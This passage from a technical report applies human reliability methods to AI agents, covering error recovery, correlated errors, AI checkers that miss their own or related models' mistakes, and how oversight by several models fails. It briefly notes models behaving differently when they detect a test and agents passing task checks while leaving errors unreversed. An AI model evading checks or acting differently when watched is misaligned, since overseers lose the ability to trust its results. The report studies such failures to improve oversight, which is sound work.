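| Location of the error | 2% | 2% | 27% | 16% |
| Repair plan | 11% | 5% | 43% | 27% |

Giving most models the exact location of the error made almost no difference, so failing to detect it is evidently not their only obstacle.

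The recovery rates understate how well agents can handle errors that can be fixed, because 15 of the 129 errors were impossible to repair and nobody knows whether another 57 can be. The researchers had repaired the remaining 57 themselves. On those that every model faced, the best model completed 54% of recoveries with a plan, but six of the 12 models completed fewer than 10%. Twelve of the 57 errors were never corrected by any model under any condition.

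In most runs, the model inherited an error from a different model, so the results may not carry over to a model's own mistakes. Most of the errors were also hard to catch because they gave no sign that anything had gone wrong. For example, when an agent turns on roaming for the wrong phone line, the system reports success. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment with planted tool faults in which agents flagged 91% of explicit errors but only 59% of plausible wrong values. A single recovery rate would therefore be misleading for agents, as it is for operators, who catch many of their slips but few of their misdiagnoses.

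Corrections do not always last. In one of the three environments, the agent corrected the error at some point in 84 of the runs with a repair plan, and later undid the correction in 13 of those. In a separate test, Dokme and colleagues corrected the error themselves before the agent continued, and the agent still undid the correction at least once in 20 of 180 runs. This resembles Serval's result with a single reminder, in that the old mistake stays in the context after somebody has corrected it.

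Finishing the task doesn't show that the agent repaired its error either. In the tests with personal apps, the original error remained in 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own checks. In some of these, the agent had made a duplicate payment and never reversed it.

Attempts at recovery can also cause new errors. If a confirmation message gets lost, an agent may assume that its action failed and try again. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark called UndoBench, in which, in 53% of trials, simple retries repeated an action that had already taken effect.

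### How much is recovery worth?

Wang and colleagues use a small model to show how recovery affects a long run. At each step the run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. A clean run becomes contaminated with probability *q*. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability *r* or fails with probability *b*, and otherwise stays contaminated. With *q* = 0.03 and *b* = 0.05, the model gives these results after 100 steps:

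| Recovery per step, *r* | Run has not failed | Run is clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Even a small chance of recovery greatly improves survival, because an error can be caught at any time before it causes a failure. Given enough time, the probability that it is caught in time is *r*/(*r* + *b*). Raising *r* from 0 to 0.05 increases survival from 0.11 to 0.31, about as much as halving the rate of new errors would.

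Wang and colleagues chose the values of *q*, *b* and *r* for illustration. With *r* = 0.25, agents eventually correct 83% of their errors. That may be realistic for errors that produce an explicit message, but in *SecondChance* the best model corrected only 21% without help. If *b* stays at 0.05, a 21% correction rate corresponds to an *r* of about 0.013 and a survival of 0.17, barely better than with no recovery.

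The model also gives every error the same chance of recovery. If agents instead never notice half of their errors and correct the other half with probability 0.5 per step, the average *r* is still 0.25, but survival after 100 steps falls from 0.64 to 0.28. This happens because most runs eventually make an error that the agent never notices. In this case, an analyst who measured only the average recovery rate would overestimate survival by more than a factor of two.

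## How independent is one AI model that checks another?

An agent can't repair an error it never notices, so a developer may have a second model check the work. The checker should have a low miss rate, which is the probability that it accepts an answer given that the first model got it wrong. It also has to accept most correct answers, since a checker that rejected everything would have a miss rate of zero.

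The miss rate has to come from the first model's own errors. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula that explains why. Let *b* be the probability that the first model makes an error on a particular task, and *t* the probability that the checker misses an error on that task. If E denotes the average over tasks, the probability of an undetected error is:

E[*bt*] = E[*b*]E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

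Multiplying the two average rates gives only the first term and leaves out the covariance, which is positive when the checker misses more errors on the tasks where the first model errs more often. Suppose that half of all tasks are hard. The first model errs on 2% of easy tasks and 38% of hard ones, and the checker misses 10% of errors on easy tasks and 70% on hard ones. If a tester plants errors evenly across the tasks, the checker misses 40% of them. But the first model makes 95% of its own errors on hard tasks, so the checker misses 67% of the first model's errors. Ghanem proposes measuring dependence by dividing the miss rate for the first model's errors by the miss rate for planted errors. The ratio is 1.7 in this example and would be 1 under independence.

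### Separately written programs

The formula extends Eckhardt and Lee's model, in which programs fail together because some inputs are hard for every programmer. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether 27 programs that people had written separately to the same specification failed independently. Ghanem reports that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ghanem also cites two 2026 preprints that repeated the experiment with coding agents and found substantial shared failure.

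Littlewood and Miller showed in 1989 that deliberate diversity can in principle make programs fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Suppose that programs written with method A fail on 18% of one kind of input and 2% of another, that method B has the opposite pattern, and that both kinds are equally common. Every program fails on 10% of inputs overall. Two programs written with method A both fail on 1.64% of inputs, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. A program written with method A and one written with method B both fail on only 0.36%, because the covariance between their failure rates is negative. The benefit comes from the methods having different weaknesses, so two teams that work separately but use the same method don't get it.

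A shared component can also prevent two checks from being independent. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two supposedly separate checks on data from a satellite catalogue. Both imported the same table of constants, so they could never disagree about the meaning of a status code. Somebody found the errors only by reading the catalogue's own definitions of the codes.

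### Shared wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Like much of the evidence on AI models, this is not a measure of the miss rate. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the average was 60%. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between accurate models, even those from different companies.

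To convert this measure to a miss rate, suppose the checker answers the question itself and accepts any answer that matches its own. Its miss rate is then the probability that it is wrong when the first model is wrong, times the probability that the two wrong answers match. If the wrong answers match 60% of the time, the miss rate is 18% when the checker is also wrong on 30% of the questions the first model gets wrong, and 54% when it is wrong on 90% of them. A more accurate checker can therefore have a lower miss rate even if its wrong answers match the first model's more often.

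*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), by Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure is hard to interpret as a measure of dependence. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model failed counts as 100% agreement. Faulty questions also make models appear to fail together. Some of the hardest questions referred to a document that the models had not received, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

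A majority vote among the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, which is true for a user who already knows which model is best. But the vote was right more often than 11 of the 15 models, and more often than the average model (74.6%). If the models had failed independently, the vote would have been right at least 98% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so when the vote was wrong, some model usually had the correct answer.

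Correlation between scores can be even more misleading. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three models act as one oracle with noise.

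But both errors contain the same outcome, which makes them correlated even for forecasters who have nothing in common. Suppose two people pick probabilities at random with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 30% of the outcomes are yes. The variance of the outcome is 0.21 and that of each forecast is 0.04, so the correlation between their errors is 0.21/0.25, or 0.84. Spiro compares 0.77 with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which is fair only if the human figures use the same definition of error on similar questions. All three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and this is better evidence of a shared bias.

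### Predicting which models fail together

Tieman and Markou tried to predict shared failures from ordinary text. They collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much each pair of models' answers shrank when a program compressed them together, which works better when texts have similar patterns. They then compared this with how often the two models gave the same wrong answer on ten other sets of questions, after correcting for how tempting each question's wrong answers were.

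Pairs of models whose text differed more shared fewer failures on all ten sets. The average rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. This relationship could help a developer shortlist checkers, but it is too weak to replace measuring the miss rate. Even the most different pairs shared wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

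Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, come closer to measuring a checker's performance. They first define a similarity score that corrects for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions, so raw agreement overstates how alike accurate models are. With *c* as the observed agreement and *e* as the agreement expected from independent models, the score is:

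(*c* − *e*)/(1 − *e*)

Their version also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option. By this score, the mistakes of more capable models were more alike.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the answers of 39 models without access to the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. The correlation between marks and similarity was still 0.35 to 0.65 after correction for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but the smaller model was 41% accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. If it was equally accurate on the answers the judge saw, the judge passed at least 30 of every 59 wrong answers, a miss rate of at least 51%. For Llama-3.1-70B, which was 51% accurate and had 67% of its answers marked correct,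 the same calculation gives a miss rate of at least 33%.

### Tests of AI checkers

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), by Lu, Teehan and colleagues, measures the miss rate directly. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, including maths, Sudoku and science questions. Each checker had to reason about a proposed answer before accepting or rejecting it.

Models that were better at solving problems missed more errors when they checked their own answers or those of models from the same family, but slightly fewer when they checked other families. Training models to reason had a similar effect. It raised the miss rate for self-checks in both families that Lu and colleagues compared before and after training, but made checks of other families more useful. One possible reason is that these models already check themselves while solving a problem, so the errors that remain are ones they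 have already failed to notice. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions, compared with 1 to 2% for the older Qwen2.5 and Llama3 families.

Lu and colleagues measure the benefit of a checker as the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the first model's accuracy. Suppose the first model is right 70% of the time and the checker accepts 95% of correct answers. If the checker misses 40% of wrong answers, 85% of the accepted answers are correct. If it misses 80%, only 73% are correct, so the check adds little. The benefit was largest when the checker came from a different model family. It was also larger for logic and maths than for factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

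These comparisons don't fully separate the effect of model family from how hard the errors are to catch. A strong model that checks itself sees only a strong model's errors, but when it checks other families, some of the errors come from weaker models and may be easier to catch. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having every checker judge wrong answers from every model. The study used six small models that can read images and five sets of questions about medical images. Models that checked their own work in a fresh context accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers on average.

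Jin and colleagues then hid which model had written each answer and adjusted for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were. All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high as for other models' errors. At those odds, a checker that accepts 60% of other models' errors would accept 78% to 93% of its own equally convincing errors. Medical images are difficult for small models, so the absolute rates may not apply to newer models or other tasks. The difference between how often a checker accepts its own errors and those of other models is more informative, because it compares each checker with itself.

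A model can prefer its own work without recognising it, because the same weakness that produced a wrong answer can make that answer look right later. The stated source of the work may also matter. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) cites a study by Tsui of 14 open models, which missed 64.5% of their own errors when checking themselves but caught the same errors when they came from an outside source. Presenting work as somebody else's may therefore help, but it can't remove a weakness that affects both producing and checking an answer.

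### A test with planted errors

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers on 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the pieces, according to the run logs. The reviewers were Claude Opus 4.6 itself, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models.

Two reviews by the original model in fresh sessions together found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7%, a statistically significant improvement. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come partly from using a better reviewer. The cheapest Gemini model did no better than the original model, although it came from a different company.

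Planted errors are convenient because the researcher knows where they are, but they are a poor test of dependence. The original model did not make them, so it is probably less likely to overlook them than its own errors. The study's records are also weak. Song could not verify the raw output behind the same-model reviews and excluded one set of 30 sessions because most of its findings appeared in the script that created the files.

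### What the checker gets to read

A checker that reads the first model's explanation can adopt its misunderstanding, much as a nurse who hears the dose before calculating it may confirm a wrong figure. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) applies this to software. If an agent misreads the requirements, its code and tests can agree and both be wrong. A second agent that writes new tests provides some protection, but less if it first reads the original agent's code, reasoning or tests. The paper leaves open whether a separate context is enough or whether the second agent must also be a different model.

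Seeing the first model's reasoning can also help a checker, because a false step may be easier to spot than a wrong final answer. To measure the net effect, a researcher would need to show one checker the same wrong answers with and without that reasoning. Song's comparisons are only indirect evidence. On a measure that combines errors found and false alarms, reviews in fresh sessions scored 28.6% and reviews in the original conversation scored 27.1%, but the difference could be chance. The fresh reviewer also did not see the original request. Withholding the request from the other models raised the scores of both Gemini models by two to three points and left GPT-5.4's almost unchanged, but Song did not test these differences for significance. In Song's earlier pilot, later reviewers who could see previous conclusions merely confirmed them.

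Hiding the answer does not make the checker independent either. When Jin and colleagues had models solve the image questions again without seeing their previous wrong answers, the models gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 79.0% of cases. The models also often relied too little on the image. When the researchers swapped it for a similar one, the models still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, about the same as the 70.4% for correct answers.

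### Why more checks help less and less

Han calculates what happens when an answer must pass several checks that share weaknesses. In the example, half of the first model's answers are right, the checks never reject a correct answer, each check misses 30% of wrong answers, and the correlation between two checks of the same wrong answer is 0.3.

| Checks passed | Accepted answers that are wrong, independent checks | Accepted answers that are wrong, correlated checks |
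|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

Correlation doesn't affect the first check, but it removes much of the benefit of later ones because, as with repeated samples, the remaining cases are the hard ones. If checkers can never catch some errors, adding more checks can only reduce the error rate so far. For example, if the first model is right 80% of the time and the checkers never catch a fifth of its errors, at least 4.8% of the accepted answers will be wrong, however many checks are run. Han also cites a study by Kohli in which nine judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent votes.

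Feeding the checker's verdict back to the first model may not help. Jin and colleagues let models revise their answers over five rounds of self-checking. Depending on the dataset, 67 to 96% of the answers that started wrong were still wrong at the end and had the checker's approval. The models corrected only 1.5 to 5.9%.

A similar problem can arise when developers use a checker to improve the first model. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) conjectures that retraining the model on the errors a fixed checker catches will leave the errors the checker misses. Suppose the model is wrong on 20% of questions and the checker misses a quarter of those errors, so 5% of all answers are undetected errors. If retraining removes every error the checker catches and changes nothing else, the model is then wrong on only 5% of questions, but the checker's miss rate rises from 25% to 100%. In practice,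 retraining might also fix some of the errors the checker misses, but developers should still measure the miss rate again afterward.

### What makes a checker more independent

The best way to reduce dependence is to give the checker evidence that the first model did not use. For a legal question this could be the text of the statute, and for the satellite data it was the catalogue's definitions. If the checker only reviews the same text, both models still depend on what they already know.

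A narrower question can also produce new evidence. Jin and colleagues had a model answer the question again without seeing its first answer, then turned any disagreement into a specific question about the image. A fresh copy of the same model answered that question without seeing either proposed answer, and its observation decided whether the original answer stood. In a first test, this withdrew approval from only 23.9% of the wrong answers that the checker had accepted, and also from 12.1% of the correct ones. The full method had a miss rate 14.6 percentage points lower than the best alternative that also hid the first answer.

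Tools and tests can check for some errors differently from any language model, because the result of running code or checking a proof doesn't depend on how plausible the answer looks. Ghanem points out that this independence covers only the faults the tool can detect. If both the code and its tests follow a mistaken requirement, the tests will pass. Somebody therefore has to write the tests from the original requirements, rather than from the first model's interpretation of them, and check that the requirements describe what users need.

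A model with different training is easier to add, and the results of Lu and colleagues and of Jin and colleagues support using one as the checker instead of the original model. But coming from a different company is weak evidence that a model is independent, since companies train their models on much of the same public text. A weak checker may also miss more errors than a capable model related to the first. The developer can compare candidates by having each one check the same few hundred wrong answers from the first model, mixed with correct ones. With 200 wrong answers, a measured miss rate of 30% has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

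## Can the human dependence model be used for AI agents?

An AI checker's miss rate on another model's errors is a conditional probability, like the conditional HEP of a second operator action. This part of the human model applies to AI unchanged, because it is a rule of probability and assumes nothing about people. The other parts rest on assumptions about operators, and only some of those hold for AI:

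| Part of the model | What it assumes about people | Does it hold for AI? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | Nothing | Yes | None needed |
| Formula with *a* | One number describes the link, and an error never makes the next one less likely | For a single pair of actions, once somebody has measured *a* | The formula is exact for two samples from one model |
| Fixed values of 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 | They give plausible results for plant operators | No | Values for repeated answers range from 0.30 to 0.85 |
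| Crew, time, location and stress | Shared conditions keep a misunderstanding alive | Not in this form | Experiments support two replacements, weights and context |
| Each action depends only on the one before | A success ends the effect of an earlier error | No | Hard questions stay hard, and old errors stay in the context |
| Recovery credit, such as 0.1 for a checker | The checker takes a fresh look | Only with a measured miss rate | Models that Jin and colleagues tested accepted 71% of their own wrong answers |
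| Floor | Causes outside the model limit reliability | The reason holds, but the number has no basis | Server errors and content filters have caused failures |
| Shared-cause event | One cause defeats a whole group of actions | Yes, if the group really shares the cause | Individual cases and simulations |

The formula holds up mainly because any conditional probability between *k* and 1 corresponds to some value of *a*, so no single pair of actions can contradict it. It makes a prediction only when an analyst applies *a* to something unmeasured, such as a third action or a better checker. THERP does this with its fixed levels, but AI results give no reason to expect those values. The values for repeated answers are all above THERP's level for moderate dependence. In Lee's comparison of agent runs, *a* is about 0.23 for departures from a task's standard path.

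### What could replace crew, location and stress?

Two copies of a model can have exactly the same weaknesses even if they run on different continents. If the model and prompt have not changed, two calls a month apart are as closely linked as two calls a minute apart. A new session is therefore a poor substitute for a change of crew, because it removes old errors from the context but keeps the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

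The idea behind NRC's IDHEAS-DEP, that a first failure changes the context of later actions, fits AI better. For an agent, part of that context is a text that researchers can read and edit. The table lists candidate coupling factors for AI:

| Shared factor | How it could link two errors | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The weakness that produces an error also makes it look right | Tested: models accept their own errors more readily than equally convincing ones from other models |
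| Training data | Different models learn the same mistake | Proposal: models do share wrong answers, but this does not isolate the data as the cause |
| Prompt | The same wording or order of options misleads every run | Partly tested, by shuffling multiple-choice options |
| Context | An agent continues from its own earlier error | Tested with planted errors in simple tasks |
| Tools | A faulty search tool or filter affects every agent that uses it | Proposal, supported by individual cases |
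| Evidence | The agent and its checker read the same incomplete document | Proposal, explored in simulation |

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, attach numbers to a similar list. They use the beta factor, which is the share of a component's failures that come from causes affecting the whole group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) calls it the default common-cause model in safety standards such as IEC 61508. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply it to an AI agent and an AI auditor that each miss 10% of faults. The last column below converts their results to THERP's scale:

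| What the agent and auditor share | Beta factor | *a* |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, prompts, tools and hosting | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Tools, safety filters or hosting, but not the model version | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| At most a cloud provider | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| No trained component, with some automatic checks | 0.05 | 0.05 |

On these figures, an auditor from another vendor would still have close to high dependence. But Ghanem and Al-Bander did not measure any of the values on audits. They inferred 0.46 from the panel of nine AI judges whose votes were worth about two independent ones, took 0.05 from the top of the range expected for diverse electronics in IEC 61508, and chose the other two values themselves. They also note that reviewers with nothing in common can still miss the same hard cases, and a list of shared components would not show this.

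### Earlier attempts at transfer

No published study appears to have applied the dependence levels of THERP or another HRA method to the errors of AI agents. Some work that combines HRA and AI uses AI to study people. For example, Xiao and colleagues simulated control-room crews with AI, and *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers other uses, such as systems that monitor operators for signs of fatigue.

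HRA researchers have started to ask how a PRA should represent AI. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) asks whether analysts can assess the AI separately or must treat it and its operators as one system. He contrasts AI that is right 94% of the time with nuclear control, which needs failure rates around one in a million. Dependence between failures would almost entirely determine whether redundant AI systems could reach that rate. Five independent systems that each fail 6% of the time would all fail together less than once in a million times. But if 1% of each system's failures came from a cause common to all five, they would all fail together at least 600 times in a million.

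Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, proposes modelling AI as a dependent failure mode and adding a simple rule-based system that takes over when risk rises. The proposal's table of failure probabilities for different input ranges is an empty template. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian networks and copulas (functions that join separate probability distributions into one).

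The most detailed attempts borrow methods from equipment reliability. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read chemical hazard statements from web pages and combined their answers by majority vote. They had no estimate of the beta factor, so they varied it from 0 to 1. Assuming a perfect voting program, this raised the upper estimate of the system's failure rate only from 6.1% to 7.1%.

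That small change doesn't show that dependence is harmless, because Tunctürk and colleagues applied the beta factor to the failure rate of the best model. That model never failed in the tests, so the calculation was bound to make the shared cause rare. The two weaker models failed on 10% and 43% of runs with several hazard statements. If these failures were independent, they would coincide in 4.3% of runs and outvote the best model. A cause shared by the two weaker models could raise that to 10%, but the calculation leaves out such a cause. In the actual runs, their failures never coincided, but only four substances were involved.

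*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses a formula like the one for a shared-cause event. It gives the system's probability of failure as *ρp* + (1 − *ρ*)*v*, where *p* is each agent's probability of failure, *ρ* is the correlation between agents, and *v* is the probability that the vote would be wrong if the agents were independent. The paper concludes that eleven agents with an error rate of 5% can meet its target of 3.4 failures per million even at a correlation of 0.99. But its formula gives a failure rate of almost 5% at that correlation, about the same as for a single agent. Even if *v* were zero, the correlation would have to stay below 0.00007 to meet the target.

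*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026), which relies at least partly on simulation, considers a panel of three AI reviewers in which two wrong votes are enough for a wrong decision. Each of four types of shared fault, such as a bad document search, raised the panel's failure rate from at most 1.3% to at least 94%. With a search fault, each of two reviewers failed 87.3% of the time and both failed 76.2% of the time, as expected if their failures are independent once the fault is present. The paper's analytical model assumes this independence, so the result is not separate evidence for it. The simulated fault is weaker than the shared event that Thornsbury and colleagues use for operators, which causes every action in the group to fail.

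*Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (2026) uses conditional probabilities instead of choosing a level of dependence. For a model that drafts an analysis and another that checks it, the paper multiplies the probability that the draft is wrong, the probability that a wrong draft passes automatic checks, and the probability that the checking model accepts a wrong draft that has passed those checks. This calculation is correct, but each probability still has to be estimated from data.

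Such data can be collected. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimates dependence from the votes of 28 language models on four tasks and predicts losses on cases not used for the estimates. In its model, dependence can differ between good and bad cases, so language models may agree more when they wrongly accept an answer than when they wrongly reject one, a difference that a single value of *a* can't represent.

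### Measuring dependence by replay

Researchers can save an AI agent's context and the state of its tools, then run the next step repeatedly, sometimes after a correct first step and sometimes after a planted error. They can't reset a human crew this way, because its members would remember what happened. Under THERP's equations, the next step's failure rate is higher by *a* after an error than after a correct step.

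Replay greatly reduces the number of runs that a measurement needs. Yang and Park had between one and five first failures for each pair of operator actions. If an agent's second step has a basic failure rate of 0.003, then in 200 replays after a planted error it would fail about 11 times at low dependence and 29 times at moderate dependence. That difference is large enough to tell the two levels apart. Collecting 200 natural errors would take about 67,000 runs if the first step had the same failure rate.

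Planting an error in the first step measures only how far one error causes the next, while natural errors also reflect tasks that are hard at both steps. Suppose the second step fails 2% of the time after a correct first step, 10% after a planted error and 30% after a natural one. The planted error raises the failure rate by 8 percentage points. The rate after a natural error is another 20 points higher, either because of shared difficulty or because natural errors are more misleading than planted ones. Clearing the context might help if the first error caused most of the increase, but a different model or better evidence would be more promising if most of it came from shared difficulty.

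Repeating one task many times gives little information about other tasks. Tunctürk and colleagues had 267 valid answers, but these covered only nine substances, so they put the effective sample size between 9 and 267. A thousand tasks with one replay each therefore give a better estimate for general use than ten tasks with a hundred replays each.

### An agent and its checker

In a hypothetical case, a company wants one model (the agent) to process insurance claims and another (the checker) to check the results. It tests them on 10,000 past claims with known outcomes. The agent gets 200 wrong, or 2%. The company also takes 200 correct results and plants an error in each. The checker reviews everything in random order and misses 20 of the planted errors (10%) and 80 of the agent's natural errors (40%).

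The planted errors supply the basic miss rate, *k* = 0.1. Subtracting the failure rate after a success, as in the replay, would not work here, because a checker can't miss an error that isn't there. The degree of dependence is:

*a* = (0.4 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1) = 0.33

This lies between THERP's moderate and high levels:

| Assumption | Errors the checker misses | Claims with an undetected error |
|---|---|---|
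| Independence | 10% | 0.2% |
| Moderate dependence | 23% | 0.46% |
| Measured, *a* = 0.33 | 40% | 0.8% |
| High dependence | 55% | 1.1% |

An analyst who multiplied the agent's error rate by the miss rate for planted errors would underestimate the undetected errors by a factor of four. The 0.8% comes directly from the agent's own errors, without the formula. The value of *a* is less certain, because planted errors may be easier to spot, for example if the amounts are implausibly large.

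With 200 errors of each kind, the 95% interval for *a* runs from about 0.25 to 0.41, which excludes both neighbouring levels. If the company had stopped after 1,000 claims and 20 natural errors, the interval would have run from 0.09 to 0.57 and included both levels.

The formula can help the company compare possible improvements. If *a* stays the same, halving the checker's basic miss rate lowers the undetected errors only from 0.8% to 0.73%. Halving *a* lowers them to 0.5%. The company should therefore first look for a checker with different weaknesses or different evidence. It would still have to test the new checker, because *a* may change when *k* changes.

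A single *a* may not be enough to predict the effect of adding a second checker. If each checker depends only on the previous one, with the same *a*, a second checker would lower the rate of undetected errors to 0.32%. If a third of the agent's errors are invisible to both checkers and each independently misses some of the rest, the rate would fall only to 0.68%. The results for one checker fit both explanations. To distinguish them, the company can give the second checker the 80 errors that the first one missed. It should miss about 32 of them under the first explanation and about 68 under the second.

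The same problem is much larger when there are many reviewers. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare two models that agree closely on how often one or two reviewers miss a fault. For nine reviewers, one model predicts that all of them miss it in 4.64% of cases, and the other predicts 0.94%. A company that relies on several reviewers therefore has to test them together.

The company must also count false alarms. If the checker rejects 5% of correct results, people have to review 490 correct results per 10,000 claims, along with the 120 errors it catches. They may start to approve rejected claims without checking them carefully, which would add a human dependence problem to the AI dependence problem.

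### When the estimate stops being valid

The measurement no longer holds once either model is updated, because the new version may make errors on different claims. Alenezi (2026), in *From Determinism to Delegation*, notes that a provider can update the model underneath an agent, so the agent never reaches a stable final state. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest rerunning the assessment whenever the model version, the prompt or the mix of tasks changes. A plant also changes its procedures and staff, but its operators' habits do not all change at once.

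*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) makes the broader objection that standard failure-rate calculations are insufficient for AI systems, because these systems can fail in ways missing from the analyst's diagrams and retraining can change how they decide. Replay does not solve this, since researchers can plant only errors they have thought of. Confining an AI component to limited inputs and outputs, as Bye suggests, would make it easier to test, but a general-purpose agent is useful partly because it lacks such limits.

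The test claims must also resemble the real ones. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) explains that a reliability figure applies only to the system's expected operating environment. Suppose the agent errs on 1% of routine claims and 6% of unusual ones, and the checker misses 20% of the errors on routine claims and 53% of those on unusual ones. If a fifth of the claims are unusual, as in the test, 0.8% of all claims have an undetected error. If half are unusual, the figure rises to 1.7%, even though the agent and checker are the same.

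A model may also behave differently when something in its context reveals that it is being tested. The company can reduce this risk, but not eliminate it, by mixing test claims into ordinary work. Simulator studies of operators have a similar problem, because crews know they are in a simulator and expect something to go wrong.

Showing that a failure rate is very low takes a very large test. To show with 95% confidence that an agent and its checker fail together less than once in 100,000 tasks, a developer needs about 300,000 tasks without a joint failure. If one joint failure occurs, the developer needs about 474,000 tasks. If each task takes an hour, 300,000 tasks take 34 years of running time, though a developer can run many at once.

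Planting errors would reduce the number of tasks needed to support the same claim. About 1,200 ordinary tasks in which the agent makes no error, plus 1,200 planted errors, all caught by the checker, would be enough. But this works only if planted errors are at least as hard to catch as natural ones. In the insurance case, the checker missed natural errors four times as often as planted ones, and a difference that large would raise the limit from one in 100,000 to four in 100,000.

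### Should AI systems have a floor?

The nuclear argument for a floor, that some causes of failure lie outside the model, also applies to AI. The only voting failure in the study by Tunctürk and colleagues came from outside their failure model. A server error removed one model's answer, and the voting program then required the remaining two to agree. One of them had omitted a hazard statement, so the correct statement lost the vote. The content-filter failures that Wang and colleagues found are another example. Adding more models of the same kind would not protect against such faults.

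A floor would also stop developers from claiming extreme reliability by multiplying untested numbers. If an agent errs on 2% of tasks and three checkers each miss 1% of planted errors, multiplying these rates gives one undetected error in 50 million tasks. No ordinary test could confirm that rate, and a small shared weakness would make the true rate many times higher.

The nuclear value of 10⁻⁵ is a poor choice for this purpose because it lacks a technical basis even for reactor crews and would be far too low in the insurance case. If a third of the agent's errors are invisible to every checker, undetected errors can't fall below 0.67% of claims, which is almost 700 times the nuclear floor. A developer who adopted 10⁻⁵ might wrongly believe that the calculation adequately allowed for unknown causes.

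The consequences of a floor also differ. A reactor crew seldom faces the combination of failures it applies to, while an AI service may handle a million tasks a day. At a joint failure probability of 10⁻⁵ per task, the service would average ten joint failures a day. These could also happen at the same time, because every copy of the model has the same weights and an update can introduce the same fault in all of them.

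A provisional floor could instead depend on how much testing supports the claim. After *n* representative tasks without a joint failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. A developer with 10,000 such tasks could claim a failure rate no lower than 0.0003, and one with 300,000 could claim 10⁻⁵. The count would restart after a model update. This rule is only a proposal. Its main advantage over a fixed floor is that a developer can lower the floor by collecting evidence. It does not protect against causes of failure that appear only in real use, so the developer would also need to check a random sample of accepted results after deployment.
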